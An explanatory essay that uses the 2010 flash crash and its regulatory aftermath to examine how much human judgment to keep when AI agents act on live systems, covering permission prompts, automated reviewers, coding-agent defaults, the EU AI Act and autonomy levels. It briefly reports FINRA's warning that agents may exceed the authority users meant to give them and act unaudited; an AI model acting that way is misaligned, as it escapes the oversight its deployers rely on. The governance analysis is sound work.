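# How much human judgment to keep in automated execution, and who decides

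## The 2010 futures sale and the choice regulators described

The flash crash was a sudden fall and recovery in US share prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The main share indices were already down more than 4% on the day when they lost another 5 to 6% within minutes, and they regained most of that later loss almost as quickly. While prices fell, a computer program was selling a very large quantity of stock-index futures for a mutual fund company. That sale is central to the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), dated 30 September and written by staff of the two US agencies that regulate these markets, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The report describes a choice about how much a person should still decide when a program carries out a task. Organisations now face the same choice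 when they let AI systems change live software or deal with customers.

### The sale

The seller managed a group of mutual funds. The regulators' staffs did not name it, but officials and later researchers identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, it began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held.

A futures contract commits two parties to a trade at a later date, at a price they agree now. The E-Mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and it settles in cash, so nobody delivers any shares. One contract is worth $50 times the index, as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*, their study of E-Mini trading that week. Each contract in this sale was worth about $55,000. To "hedge" here means to sell E-Minis while owning shares, so that if the market falls, the gain on the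 futures offsets the loss on the shares.

A seller who offers 75,000 contracts at once will run out of buyers near the current price. Large sellers therefore often use an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to the market by fixed rules. Waddell & Reed used a bank's program but chose the settings itself. It set the pace with a participation rate, the program's target share of recent market volume, and chose 9% of the contracts traded over the previous minute. It set no lowest price and no minimum time, and the program finished the sale in about 20 minutes.

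The CFTC and SEC staffs described three ways a customer can execute a large trade. The customer can engage an intermediary, who either arranges a block trade (a single large deal) or manages the position; enter orders into the market by hand; or use an execution algorithm, which can take price, time or volume into account. The customer therefore makes "a choice as to how much human judgment is involved while executing a trade".

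Within the previous twelve months, the same company had chosen a different method for a sale at least as large. Its traders entered some orders by hand over the course of a day and also ran several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, an average of fewer than 250 a minute. In May the average was about 3,750 a minute, fifteen times as fast.

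The comparison can't show that human involvement made the difference, because in May people placed fewer of the orders and the algorithm also responded to fewer facts about the market. An algorithm with a price limit would have slowed or stopped on 6 May without anyone intervening. Somebody at the company did exercise judgment in May, but only once, before the sale started, when they decided that the program needed to track only volume. When people exercise judgment and what they decide matter at least as much as how much judgment they exercise.

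In the New York Times story reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), officials explain the hurry only by speculating that it was already late in the trading day. At 2:32 the stock market had less than an hour and a half to run, so a five-hour sale would have meant waiting until the next morning with the shares unprotected. According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), a CFTC staff member called the choice of time "unfortunate" because markets were already under stress. The timing was also a human choice, and no change to the algorithm would have corrected it.

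### How a 9% rule speeds up

Anyone who sets a participation rate relies on volume, the number of contracts that change hands, to indicate how much selling the market can absorb. On most days it is a good enough guide. Kirilenko and colleagues found that about 99 E-Minis changed hands each second over the three days before the crash, or some 5,900 a minute. Nine per cent of that is about 530 a minute. Selling 75,000 contracts at that pace takes roughly two hours and twenty minutes, so a manager who chose the 9% setting with an ordinary day in mind might have thought it fairly cautious. For the same setting to produce 3,750 sales a minute, market volume has to reach about 42,000 a minute, seven times the ordinary level, and on 6 May it reached at least that.

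Much of the extra volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long. They were probably among the first to buy from the algorithm. They built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of the market's total volume. When one such firm sells a contract to another, volume rises, but the number of contracts that still need a lasting owner stays the same.

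Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute and the algorithm sells 900 in the next. Fast traders then start passing contracts among themselves, which triples volume to 30,000 without bringing in any new buyers. The algorithm triples its sales to 2,700, although the extra trading did nothing to absorb what it had already sold.

The algorithm's own sales also count toward the volume it tracks. Let V be the volume that everyone else would have traded anyway in a minute, S the number of contracts the algorithm sells in that minute, and k the number of times each of those contracts changes hands within the minute, counting the first sale. The algorithm then sells 0.09 × (V + kS) contracts in the next minute. If its selling settles at a steady rate, that rate is 0.09V / (1 − 0.09k). If V is 10,000 and each contract trades only once, the algorithm sells about 990 a minute. If each trades five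 times, it sells about 1,640, and if each trades ten times, 9,000. Once k passes about 11, its selling never settles and grows every minute. This toy model leaves out prices and the buyers who leave when prices drop, but it shows how one ordinary setting can produce a slow sale or a very fast one, depending on how other people's computers trade.

The most extreme case on 6 May came between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, when high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but increased their net holdings by only about 200. Under the company's rule of selling 9% of volume, that trading was a reason to sell about 2,400 more contracts, although it had taken only about 200 off the market.

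Meanwhile, almost no real buyers were left. Standing orders to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 and about $58 million by 2:45. The price dropped a further 1.7% in the last 15 seconds of the decline.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the exchange fixes a price range for each contract (six index points for the E-Mini) and pauses trading when a cascade of orders would push the price outside it. During the pause traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders execute. An auction like the one that opens each trading day then sets a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and prices steadied and soon began to rise.

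The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51. It had sold some 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or around 2,700 a minute, and it sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes, or about 6,700 a minute, while prices were recovering. Rapid selling therefore did harm when buyers were missing, but was not enough by itself to push prices down. A rule based on volume alone could not account for whether buyers were present.

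### When people took over

In individual shares, people at many firms then took over from machines at about the same time, and the worst prices of the day followed. That is a reason to be careful about concluding that a person should have been in charge of the futures sale throughout.

Many firms that stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved beyond set thresholds, so that traders and risk managers could assess the market before trading resumed. At about 2:45 many of these systems paused. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, how the moves affected their risk limits and the day's profit, and whether their systems could handle the load. They also had to guess whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades, which could leave a firm holding a position after the trade meant to offset it had been cancelled.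 Several told the regulators' staffs that they had feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

These were sensible questions, and answering them took minutes. In the meantime, some firms offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could not keep up, so they followed only some of their securities.

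With those firms gone, an order to sell at whatever price was available could be filled at a stub quote, a placeholder price far from the market that a dealer posts only to satisfy a duty to quote continuously. Shares in the consultancy Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. *The Flash Crash* by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), a separate paper with the same short title, repeats this example. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most of the index's recovery happened during the same period.

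Each firm's pause worked as its designers intended and probably protected that firm. The trouble arose because many firms paused together, and the people who took over from the machines couldn't handle as much as the machines had. The exchange's five-second halt, by contrast, stopped everyone in that market at once, so no trader faced a market that was running on without the others, and trading could restart without anyone having to assess the situation first. The checks people made during the firms' pauses did end the episode, though they kept those firms out of the market for a quarter of an hour. Once the firms had verified their data and systems, they came back, and by about 3:00 most securities traded at sensible prices again.

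### The dispute over cause

Accounts differ on how much of this the algorithm caused. The seller, Waddell & Reed, objected first. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it maintained that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily, and that the E-Mini had rallied during its sale. The E-Mini did rally, but only in the later part of the sale, after 35,000 contracts had been sold into a falling market. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, took a middle position in *Crash Cart* (2010), arguing that there was "no one culprit" and that the large sale hit a market already nervous from bad news in Europe.

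The finance blogger J. R. Varma criticized the official account more sharply in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (2010). He read it as implying that the trouble began once the algorithm had sold its first 3,300 contracts, worth about $180 million. A trade of that size is not outlandish. He argued that somebody must have sold a few thousand contracts quickly before, and that the regulators should have compared those occasions with this one. He also called the feedback between the algorithm and the fast traders "pure speculation" and asked for a simulation or some other sound method to demonstrate it.

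Varma seems to have misread the figure of 3,300 contracts. It is the net holding that high-frequency traders had built up, and they were only some of the buyers. By 2:41 the algorithm had been running for nine minutes, and even at ordinary volumes a 9% rule would have sold more than 4,500 contracts by then. The figure matters because it was close to the most that high-frequency traders held at any time from 3 to 6 May, and the company had 75,000 contracts to sell. Kirilenko and colleagues had the exchange's record of every E-Mini trade on those four days, across more than 15,000 accounts. They identified the high-frequency traders as the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and a larger group of slower intermediaries never held more than 1,500.

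Varma's complaint about the feedback is harder to dismiss, and the published totals give it some support. If nearly 140,000 contracts were a third of the market between 2:41 and 2:44, total volume in those minutes was around 420,000, and the algorithm's 9% target would have been about 38,000. Yet it sold only about 35,000 in the whole period from 2:32 to 2:45. The rule's one-minute lag explains some of the difference, but the algorithm may well have been running behind its target just when the feedback should have been strongest. The arithmetic behind the feedback is sound, but it is less certain how much the feedback added to the selling on the way down.

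Kirilenko and colleagues also asked whether the high-frequency traders changed their behaviour as prices collapsed. They compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in price, and found that the relationship during the fall was statistically much the same as on the three days before. For the slower intermediaries, it did change. The high-frequency traders therefore kept trading much as they had on the previous three days, which included selling about 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt. The researchers make no causal claim from these regressions. Their paper is also not an independent check on the official account, because the regulators' staffs had based part of their E-Mini narrative on an early version of it.

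Accounts differ even on how the algorithm placed its orders. Kirilenko and colleagues report the view of Nanex, a market data firm, that the seller never submitted orders that would trade immediately with waiting buyers. But they also cite Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the sale and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. If Nanex were right, the algorithm would have sold only to buyers who came forward, and it would be much harder to blame.

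Days after the official findings came out, Drum (2010) quoted a New York Times report that regulators had found no market manipulation behind the plunge. In 2015, however, the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large sell orders he did not intend to execute in order to make selling pressure look greater than it was.

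Aldrich and colleagues tested this with the full list of waiting orders at each millisecond, where earlier studies had mostly used completed trades. They found that sell orders far from the current price built up in the hour before the crash, as the accusation would predict. But imbalances that far away had little or no relation to later price movements, and they judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash. Their data were consistent with the official explanation, a large sale executed in a disruptive way in an already stressed market, and in their simulation such a sale produced a crash without any news. This goes some way towards what Varma had asked for, but they concede that it isn't proof, because nobody can rerun the day and they could not rule out that some trading program had reacted to distant orders like Sarao's.

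They were also less sure than the regulators that the five-second halt ended the fall. Reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had been arriving later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards, close to the time of the halt. The halt, the labels or both may have brought buyers back.

Someone deciding how to supervise an automated system can leave much of this unsettled. Whoever or whatever started the fall, the company had given its algorithm a single measure to follow, and that measure stopped indicating what the company needed to know. The program had no instruction to stop at a bad price, so it sold through both the fall and the recovery. None of the critics disputes that, and the argument over Sarao doesn't change what happened at the firms where people took over from paused systems.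 It is less certain that the halt itself caused the recovery, so the events of 2010 don't prove that a short pause fixes a runaway system.

### Where judgment can enter

By 2013 the CFTC was treating the problem as general. In its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments*, it observed that traditional safeguards had relied on human judgment and human speeds, while trading had moved to much faster machines. The same mismatch now arises with AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as refunding a customer or changing the settings of a production system. A production system is the live software and data that an organisation and its customers depend on. The developer is the company that makes the model or the agent product, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the agent in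 its own systems or with its customers.

An execution algorithm like the one used in 2010 follows fixed rules, so anyone who knows them can work out beforehand what it will do at seven times the usual volume. An agent chooses its own steps, which makes it more useful but makes calculations like those above mostly impossible. A person's judgment can still enter at four points, each of which has a counterpart in the events of 6 May.

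People can set limits beforehand, such as the 9% rate and the exchange's six-point range. An agent's limits specify which systems it may touch and how much it may spend or delete. They determine its reach, meaning how many systems, records or people one mistaken action can affect. Often nobody sets these limits deliberately, and the agent runs on defaults. Limits don't slow execution, but they guard only against problems somebody anticipated; for example, nobody at the fund company had set a minimum price.

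Under prior approval, a person must approve an action before it runs, usually by answering a permission prompt, the message in which an agent asks for approval of one action. A trader who types in each order by hand is doing much the same thing. The average E-Mini trade was about five contracts, so selling 3,750 contracts a minute meant about 750 trades a minute, or roughly twelve a second, too many for anyone to consider individually. Either the person approves the plan as a whole, or the work slows to a pace a person can follow, as it did in the company's earlier sale. Some organisations replace the person with an automated reviewer, a separate program that allows or blocks an agent's actions. Human and automated reviewers both have a catch rate, the share of harmful actions they stop.

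People can also watch the work and have the power to stop it. The steep part of the fall lasted about four and a half minutes, so somebody watching the sale would have had that long to notice the fall, suspect the algorithm and switch it off, even though the European news could plausibly have explained the fall. Someone also has to take over the work when it stops. The transfer of a case from an agent to a person is called a handoff, and the experience of share-trading firms in 2010 shows what can happen when many handoffs arrive at once.

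Finally, people can review what happened afterwards and reverse it where possible. After the market closed on 6 May, the exchanges agreed to cancel all trades made at prices 60% or more away from the earlier price. The review worked for those trades because the exchanges had the power to undo them. But firms did not know during the crash which trades would stand, and this was part of the reason buyers stayed away. Several firms told the regulators' staffs that the uncertainty had affected how willing they were to trade.

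## Who decides how much human judgment to keep

Deciding how much human judgment to keep in a trade involves several powers, which different parties can hold. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC treated the amount of judgment as the customer's choice. On 6 May 2010 the customer chose how fast to sell, but a bank had supplied the program, one exchange stopped the futures market for five seconds, and the share exchanges decided after the close which trades would stand.

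Someone sets the goal and the limits, and someone chooses the default, the setting that applies when nobody chooses another. The person who can override the default is often someone else. Whoever runs the system that receives an action, such as an exchange or a database, can refuse the action. Someone may also be able to stop a run that has started, and someone has to answer for the result to customers, an employer or a court. The table shows who held each power in the 2010 sale and who usually holds it in a company that uses a coding agent, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a computer.

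| Power | The 2010 futures sale | A company using a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and limits | Waddell & Reed chose the size of the sale and the 9% rate, and set no price or time limit | The employee who gives the task sets the goal; the company decides which systems the agent can reach |
| Choosing the default | Probably Barclays, which supplied the program | The developer, unless the company's administrator fixes another |
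| Overriding the default | Waddell & Reed | The administrator, for everyone; each user, where the administrator allows it |
| Refusing an action at the receiving system | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange; Barclays could probably have held orders back before they got there | Whoever controls the database, code store or cloud account |
| Stopping a run | Waddell & Reed or Barclays could probably have stopped the program; the exchange stopped the whole market | The user, the administrator or the developer |
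| Answering for the result | Waddell & Reed took much of the public blame; the funds it managed bore the cost of any contracts sold too cheaply | The company answers to its customers; what it can recover from the developer depends on their contract |

### Who set the 2010 algorithm

The table names Barclays on the basis of press accounts, since the official report describes the customer and its algorithm but not the broker. About three weeks after the report's release, Flood explained in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* that Waddell & Reed was not a member of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and so could not trade E-Minis there directly. Barclays Capital executed the sale as Waddell & Reed's broker, using Barclays' own algorithm. A CFTC spokesman confirmed to Flood that an executing broker had handled the trade. The New York Times story reproduced in *Flash Crash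 report released* gives the same division of roles, with Barclays providing a widely used program and Waddell & Reed setting the parameters.

Flood's sources also disputed that the algorithm was crude. Eric Hunsader, the founder of Nanex, thought it had clearly taken price into account, and others told Flood that it had often handled much larger trades without trouble. The CFTC spokesman replied that staff had interviewed both the trader and the broker, and that the agency was confident in its description. The claim about larger trades is hard to reconcile with the official figures, at least for this market. In the twelve months before 6 May, traders ran only two single-day selling programs in the E-Mini as large as this one, and one of those was Waddell & Reed's own earlier, partly manual sale. The algorithm may have handled larger trades in other markets, or over several days.

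The Trade's *Mixed signals on 6 May* asks whether the algorithm had a price setting and, if so, whether somebody overrode it. According to the article, it is unlikely, though not impossible, that the parameters left out price. If Barclays offered a price limit and the fund company left it blank, the default mattered a great deal. A program that would not start until the customer had entered a price limit or deliberately declined one would have left the company just as free to trade without a limit, and made it much harder to omit one by accident. The article also asks why traders did not step in once they saw what the algorithm was doing, and whoever could have stopped it seems not to have tried.

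### What regulators took out of the customer's hands

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. It ended "naked access", in which some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identity without going through the broker's checks. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to reject orders that would take a customer over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also reject likely mistakes, meaning orders that duplicate others or fall outside sensible bounds for price or size, judged either one at a time or over a short period.

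The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker can't hand over the financial limits to a customer. It may hand over certain regulatory checks by written contract, but only to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer and knows the final client better, and the broker remains responsible for them. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

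The rule would not have governed the 2010 sale, because it covers securities and the E-Mini is a future. A matching rule for futures might not have stopped the sale either. The algorithm's orders were small, so a size limit on each would have let them through. A credit limit might also have failed, because it depends on what the broker thinks the customer can pay for, and this customer already owned the shares it was hedging. A price check, or a limit on selling over a short period, could have caught the problem if Barclays had set it tightly enough. The SEC wrote the financial controls to limit the broker's exposure. These controls cap what a customer can do, but within the cap the customer still chooses how much human judgment to use.

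A broker can also hold this control in law without exercising it. *Market Access*, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, reports that some firms relied on vendors' tools for their financial limits without understanding how the tools worked. Others let a trading venue set their thresholds, and some weren't sure what their thresholds were. The SEC first enforced the rule in 2013, against Knight Capital, a broker whose own software had sent out a large number of unintended orders.

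After the crash, the CFTC and SEC set up the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, whose eight members included former heads of both agencies and several economists. Its advice was not binding. In *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (February 2011), the committee backed the SEC's rule and urged the CFTC to impose similar duties on futures brokers that pass algorithmic orders to an exchange. Firms would then have to show that they had worked out how an algorithm would behave in several kinds of volatile market. The committee also questioned whether regulators should ever allow a large-order algorithm to sell far below the current price "without a pause for human review". This is the closest the recommendations come to requiring a minimum of human judgment, but the formal recommendation only asked the agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of restricting such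 orders.

When exchanges pause trading, they make the decision for every customer at once. Under a pilot scheme that began in June 2010, trading in a share stopped on all US markets for at least five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The scheme first covered the companies in the S&P 500, then from September about a thousand of the largest. The committee wanted pauses for all but the least traded shares, but it saw two faults in them. One mistaken trade could set off a pause, and the pause ran its full length even if buyers had already returned. The committee therefore preferred to start with price bands, within which trading could continue, and to pause only if the missing buyers or sellers did not appear.

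They were less sure how long a pause should last. They thought the Chicago exchange's five-second stop had worked on 6 May, but that after serious news five seconds might give only computers time to respond, so they asked for a study of a second, longer stage. They thought the market-wide halts, which could last an hour or two, were too long for electronic trading, and suggested as little as ten minutes for the first. Under the rules in force in 2010, a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index after 2:30 p.m. would not have caused a halt, and the steep fall on 6 May began at 2:41.

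The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out these duties in more detail for investment firms that trade by algorithm or give clients direct electronic access to a market. The UK kept the regulation in its law after leaving the EU. Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must test it away from its production systems and check that it will keep working in stressed markets. A person designated by senior management must authorise its release. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of trading venues.

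While the algorithm is running, the trader in charge and a risk function that does not answer to that trader must both monitor it in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm may send an order that its own controls have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the request, and a designated person must authorise it.

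A firm that buys its software from someone else is still fully responsible for meeting these requirements and must understand the software well enough to do so. When the firm gives clients direct access, only the firm may set or change the limits on their orders, even if the clients have their own controls. A fund company that traded through such a firm today would face limits it could not remove.

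The firm also assesses itself each year. Its risk function writes a report, which internal auditors examine and senior management approves. The assessment includes stress tests at twice the highest message traffic and trading volume of the previous six months. That looks low compared with the events of 2010. Waddell & Reed's earlier sale ran at fewer than 250 contracts a minute. If that had been its busiest period, a test at double the rate would have reached about 500 a minute, far below the average of 3,750 in its May sale.

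### Four grounds for giving someone the decision

The customer has a good claim to decide because it knows the task. Waddell & Reed knew what it was hedging and what a delay might cost, and a company that uses a coding agent knows which of its databases it can't replace. But neither sees everything that matters. Waddell & Reed could not foresee how fast traders would trade its contracts among themselves, and the company sees only its own use of the agent, while the developer can see the behavior of many users.

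Another reason to let the customer decide is that the customer bears the loss, and people take more care when their own money is at stake. However, the people who bear the loss do not always make the decision. Investors in the funds owned the shares and would have lost money on a bad sale, but they did not choose the settings.

Both grounds fail when the harm falls on other people. Many of the 20,000 share trades at absurd prices on 6 May came from retail customers' orders that had nothing to do with the futures sale. A careful, well-informed company could still ignore harm to such people. Suppose that waiting for a person's approval costs a company $10 per action and prevents, on average, $4 of loss to the company and $20 of loss to its customers. The wait is worthwhile overall because it prevents $24 of loss for $10, but the company will skip it because it would be spending $10 to save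 itself $4. More information would not change the company's decision, since its estimates are already correct.

The law could get the company to count the full $24 by making it pay for the harm, provided a court can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford to pay. In 2010 tracing it would have been very hard. Regulators and researchers argued for years about how much the sale had contributed. An investor who sold shares at half their earlier price, too small a drop for the exchanges to cancel the trade, would have struggled to prove whose orders were to blame.

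So the customer can't be the only one to decide. Somebody else has to set a minimum and have the power to enforce it. The Chicago exchange had that power, because every E-Mini order passed through its computers and it could act faster than any regulator. But it didn't know why the fund company was selling, which is a reason to let it set only the outer limit. Trading rules now divide the decision in roughly this way, with brokers and exchanges setting the outer limits and the customer choosing within them.

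For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent of the exchange is the system the agent acts on. A database that rejects deletions unless a second person has signed in will reject them whatever the agent's own settings are. But the deployer usually controls that database, so a minimum protects the deployer's customers only if the deployer chooses to set one. There is no broker between the agent and the database with a legal duty of its own. The developer comes closest to filling that role, because every user starts from the settings it ships.

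### The default in Claude Code

Anthropic used that position in August 2026. Its coding agent, Claude Code, had relied on permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on the company's individual and team plans would start in "auto mode", in which an automated reviewer replaces the prompts. Anthropic based the change partly on its own tests, in which the reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. An update on 22 October announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans.

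Large organisations kept more control over the decision. In August, Anthropic kept auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and for those who reach Claude through the programming interface or a cloud provider, to give administrators time to review the change. It planned to make auto mode their default within about a month. In October it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before the change reached them. An administrator can fix one default for the whole organisation or switch auto mode off. Garner Health, a health company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

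Individual users lose one kind of choice in the new auto mode. Claude Code lets users write rules that allow a type of command without a prompt, and most of these rules still apply before the reviewer sees anything. Anthropic suspends the broadest ones until the user switches to another mode. A rule that allows every Python command, for example, allows practically anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. The reviewer should never approve actions that send code or secrets outside, so a user who wants one must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own prohibitions, which hold even when an employee asks for the action.

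According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands in June 2026. Five percent of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to have the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Many people had therefore overridden the old default in favor of less review.

Anthropic sells a product that becomes more valuable as it does more work unattended, and Anthropic also sets the default for how much it does unattended. The same announcement credits auto mode with about 25% more code submissions among the team and enterprise customers who adopted it, and with making it practical to leave the newest models running for hours. Anthropic or its contractors produced the safety evidence. A developer in that position could sincerely believe its tests and still be slow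 to look for results that would make it reverse the change.

Deployers can change the default, and Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Being able to change the default works well for a company with an administrator who reads the notices and knows which changes are high-stakes. It is less useful to a small firm on a team plan where nobody has that job. There the default is effectively the decision, and following Anthropic's advice means changing a setting that Anthropic chose. The option doesn't help third parties, who can't change anyone's settings. For them, the more valuable part of the change may be that it sets aside broad rules, since this restrains users who had given up on review.

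OpenAI chose a different default for Codex, its coding agent. According to its documentation in late 2025, Codex could by default edit files and run commands inside the folder of a version-controlled project without asking, but had to ask before going outside the folder or using the network. This boundary limits the agent's reach without anyone having to judge whether a particular command is dangerous, but it doesn't protect the folder's contents. By mid-2026 Codex also had an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode, and Anthropic's comparison tests include both. As developers, both companies choose the initial setting, which deployers can then loosen or tighten.

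### What the law asks of developers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that provides an AI system and the organisation that deploys it. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The oversight required depends on the system's risk, context and autonomy. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance.

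Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the provider if it finds a serious risk. If a system has a stop button, the provider must therefore make sure that someone can operate it in time, and the deployer must assign it to someone with the authority and willingness to press it.

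According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The duties also will not cover many of the agents relevant here. A coding agent that changes an online shop's database, or a service agent that refunds a customer, will not usually count as high-risk, so the developer and deployer will mostly divide the powers by contract and default settings.

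Financial supervisors have so far applied existing duties to agents. In its oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that agents might act without a person validating their actions, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and be hard to audit afterwards. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a person in the loop and how to track and restrict agents' actions, but added no new rule. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) decided in 2025 against separate rules for AI and relies on existing ones, including a regime that holds named senior managers accountable for their part of a firm. In January 2026 it opened a review of AI's long-term effect on retail finance, including the effect of agents that act for consumers. Neither supervisor gave firms a list of actions that need a person. The choice is therefore left to the firm, roughly as the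 2010 report left it to the customer, but the firm must be able to defend its choice.

### Capability and permission

A firm that has to defend how much human judgment it keeps needs a method for deciding. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose one they developed at the oil company ExxonMobil. An employee may be able to do a job alone and still need permission, so they rate an agent both on what it is able to do and on what it is permitted to do. They call the second rating its "allowed autonomy level".

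There are five allowed levels. At the first, the agent does a single bounded task when a person calls on it. At the second, it gives advice and people carry out every action. At the third, it acts under supervision, and its actions must be approved, be reversible, or come with a way to limit the damage. At the fourth, people set the goal and constraints but no longer supervise each step. At the fifth, they set only policies. The capability rating determines the highest feasible level. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if not, move down a level and ask again. If even the lowest level is too risky, the organisation must redesign the application before using it.

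Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use, each held one level below what it could technically do. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream, so a person approves the consequential steps. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

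The proposal is useful mainly because a company that upgrades its agent must decide separately whether to give the more capable model more authority. But the two cases illustrate the method without testing it. The paper reports no accident rates and leaves for later the question of whether different reviewers would assign the same level. The method leaves the decisive question, whether the risk is acceptable, to the company's existing risk questionnaire. The ceiling also depends on how much accountability the organisation is willing to assume, which repeats the argument from bearing the loss. A company that doesn't expect to pay for harm to outsiders could formally accept a great deal of accountability and set the level too high.

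### Blame without control

In the system that advises engineers, accountability stays with the person who decides, which Zheng and colleagues count as an advantage. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, gives a reason for caution in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest person can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Control has spread across designers, managers and machines, but people still tend to assign responsibility to an individual at the controls.

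Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. At Three Mile Island, operators took much of the blame although an indicator had misled them about whether a valve was shut. On flight 447, the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand when the autopilot disconnected. In both cases people made real mistakes, but they had poor information and were in situations that others had designed.

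Permission prompts can put an employee in the same position. Someone who approves a destructive command after a hundred harmless ones has formally made a decision. But if the prompt gave little context and the company expected the work by the afternoon, the approval mostly shows who gave it. A company could keep such prompts because they leave a record of consent, even when it knows they stop very little.

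Elish's argument doesn't excuse everyone close to a failure. Waddell & Reed was the party nearest to the 2010 sale, and the official report drew attention to it by omitting the broker. But the company had chosen the algorithm's settings and had used a slower method before, so it had the control that Elish's operators lacked. Her argument provides a test to apply before an accident, which is whether the person who will answer for an action has the time, information and authority to prevent it. The EU trading regulation partly meets that test by requiring that risk staff have enough authority to challenge traders. A deployer that can't give its reviewers comparable authority should place the responsibility higher up, with whoever decided how much the agent could do without them.

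## Which actions need a person, and at what point

One level of autonomy rarely suits everything an agent does. A coding agent may edit a scratch file one minute and delete a customer database the next. The method that Zheng and colleagues developed at ExxonMobil gives each application a single level, which would not suit both actions. A deployer can instead list the types of action its agent could take, rate each one, and work out which are worth asking a person about first.

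### Listing and rating the actions

The list of actions that need a person should start from the tools and passwords the agent holds, because these determine what it can do by mistake. An agent used only to tidy test data can also delete live data if its password opens both databases. A general tool such as the command line needs several entries, since the same delete command is harmless in a temporary folder but can destroy important data on a live server.

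Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give to agents. Participants might accept a type of permission in one setting and refuse it in another, depending on its scope, the task and the environment. Whether an action needs a person depends mostly on four things: whether anyone can undo it, how far it reaches, how soon a mistake would show, and whether the user asked for it.

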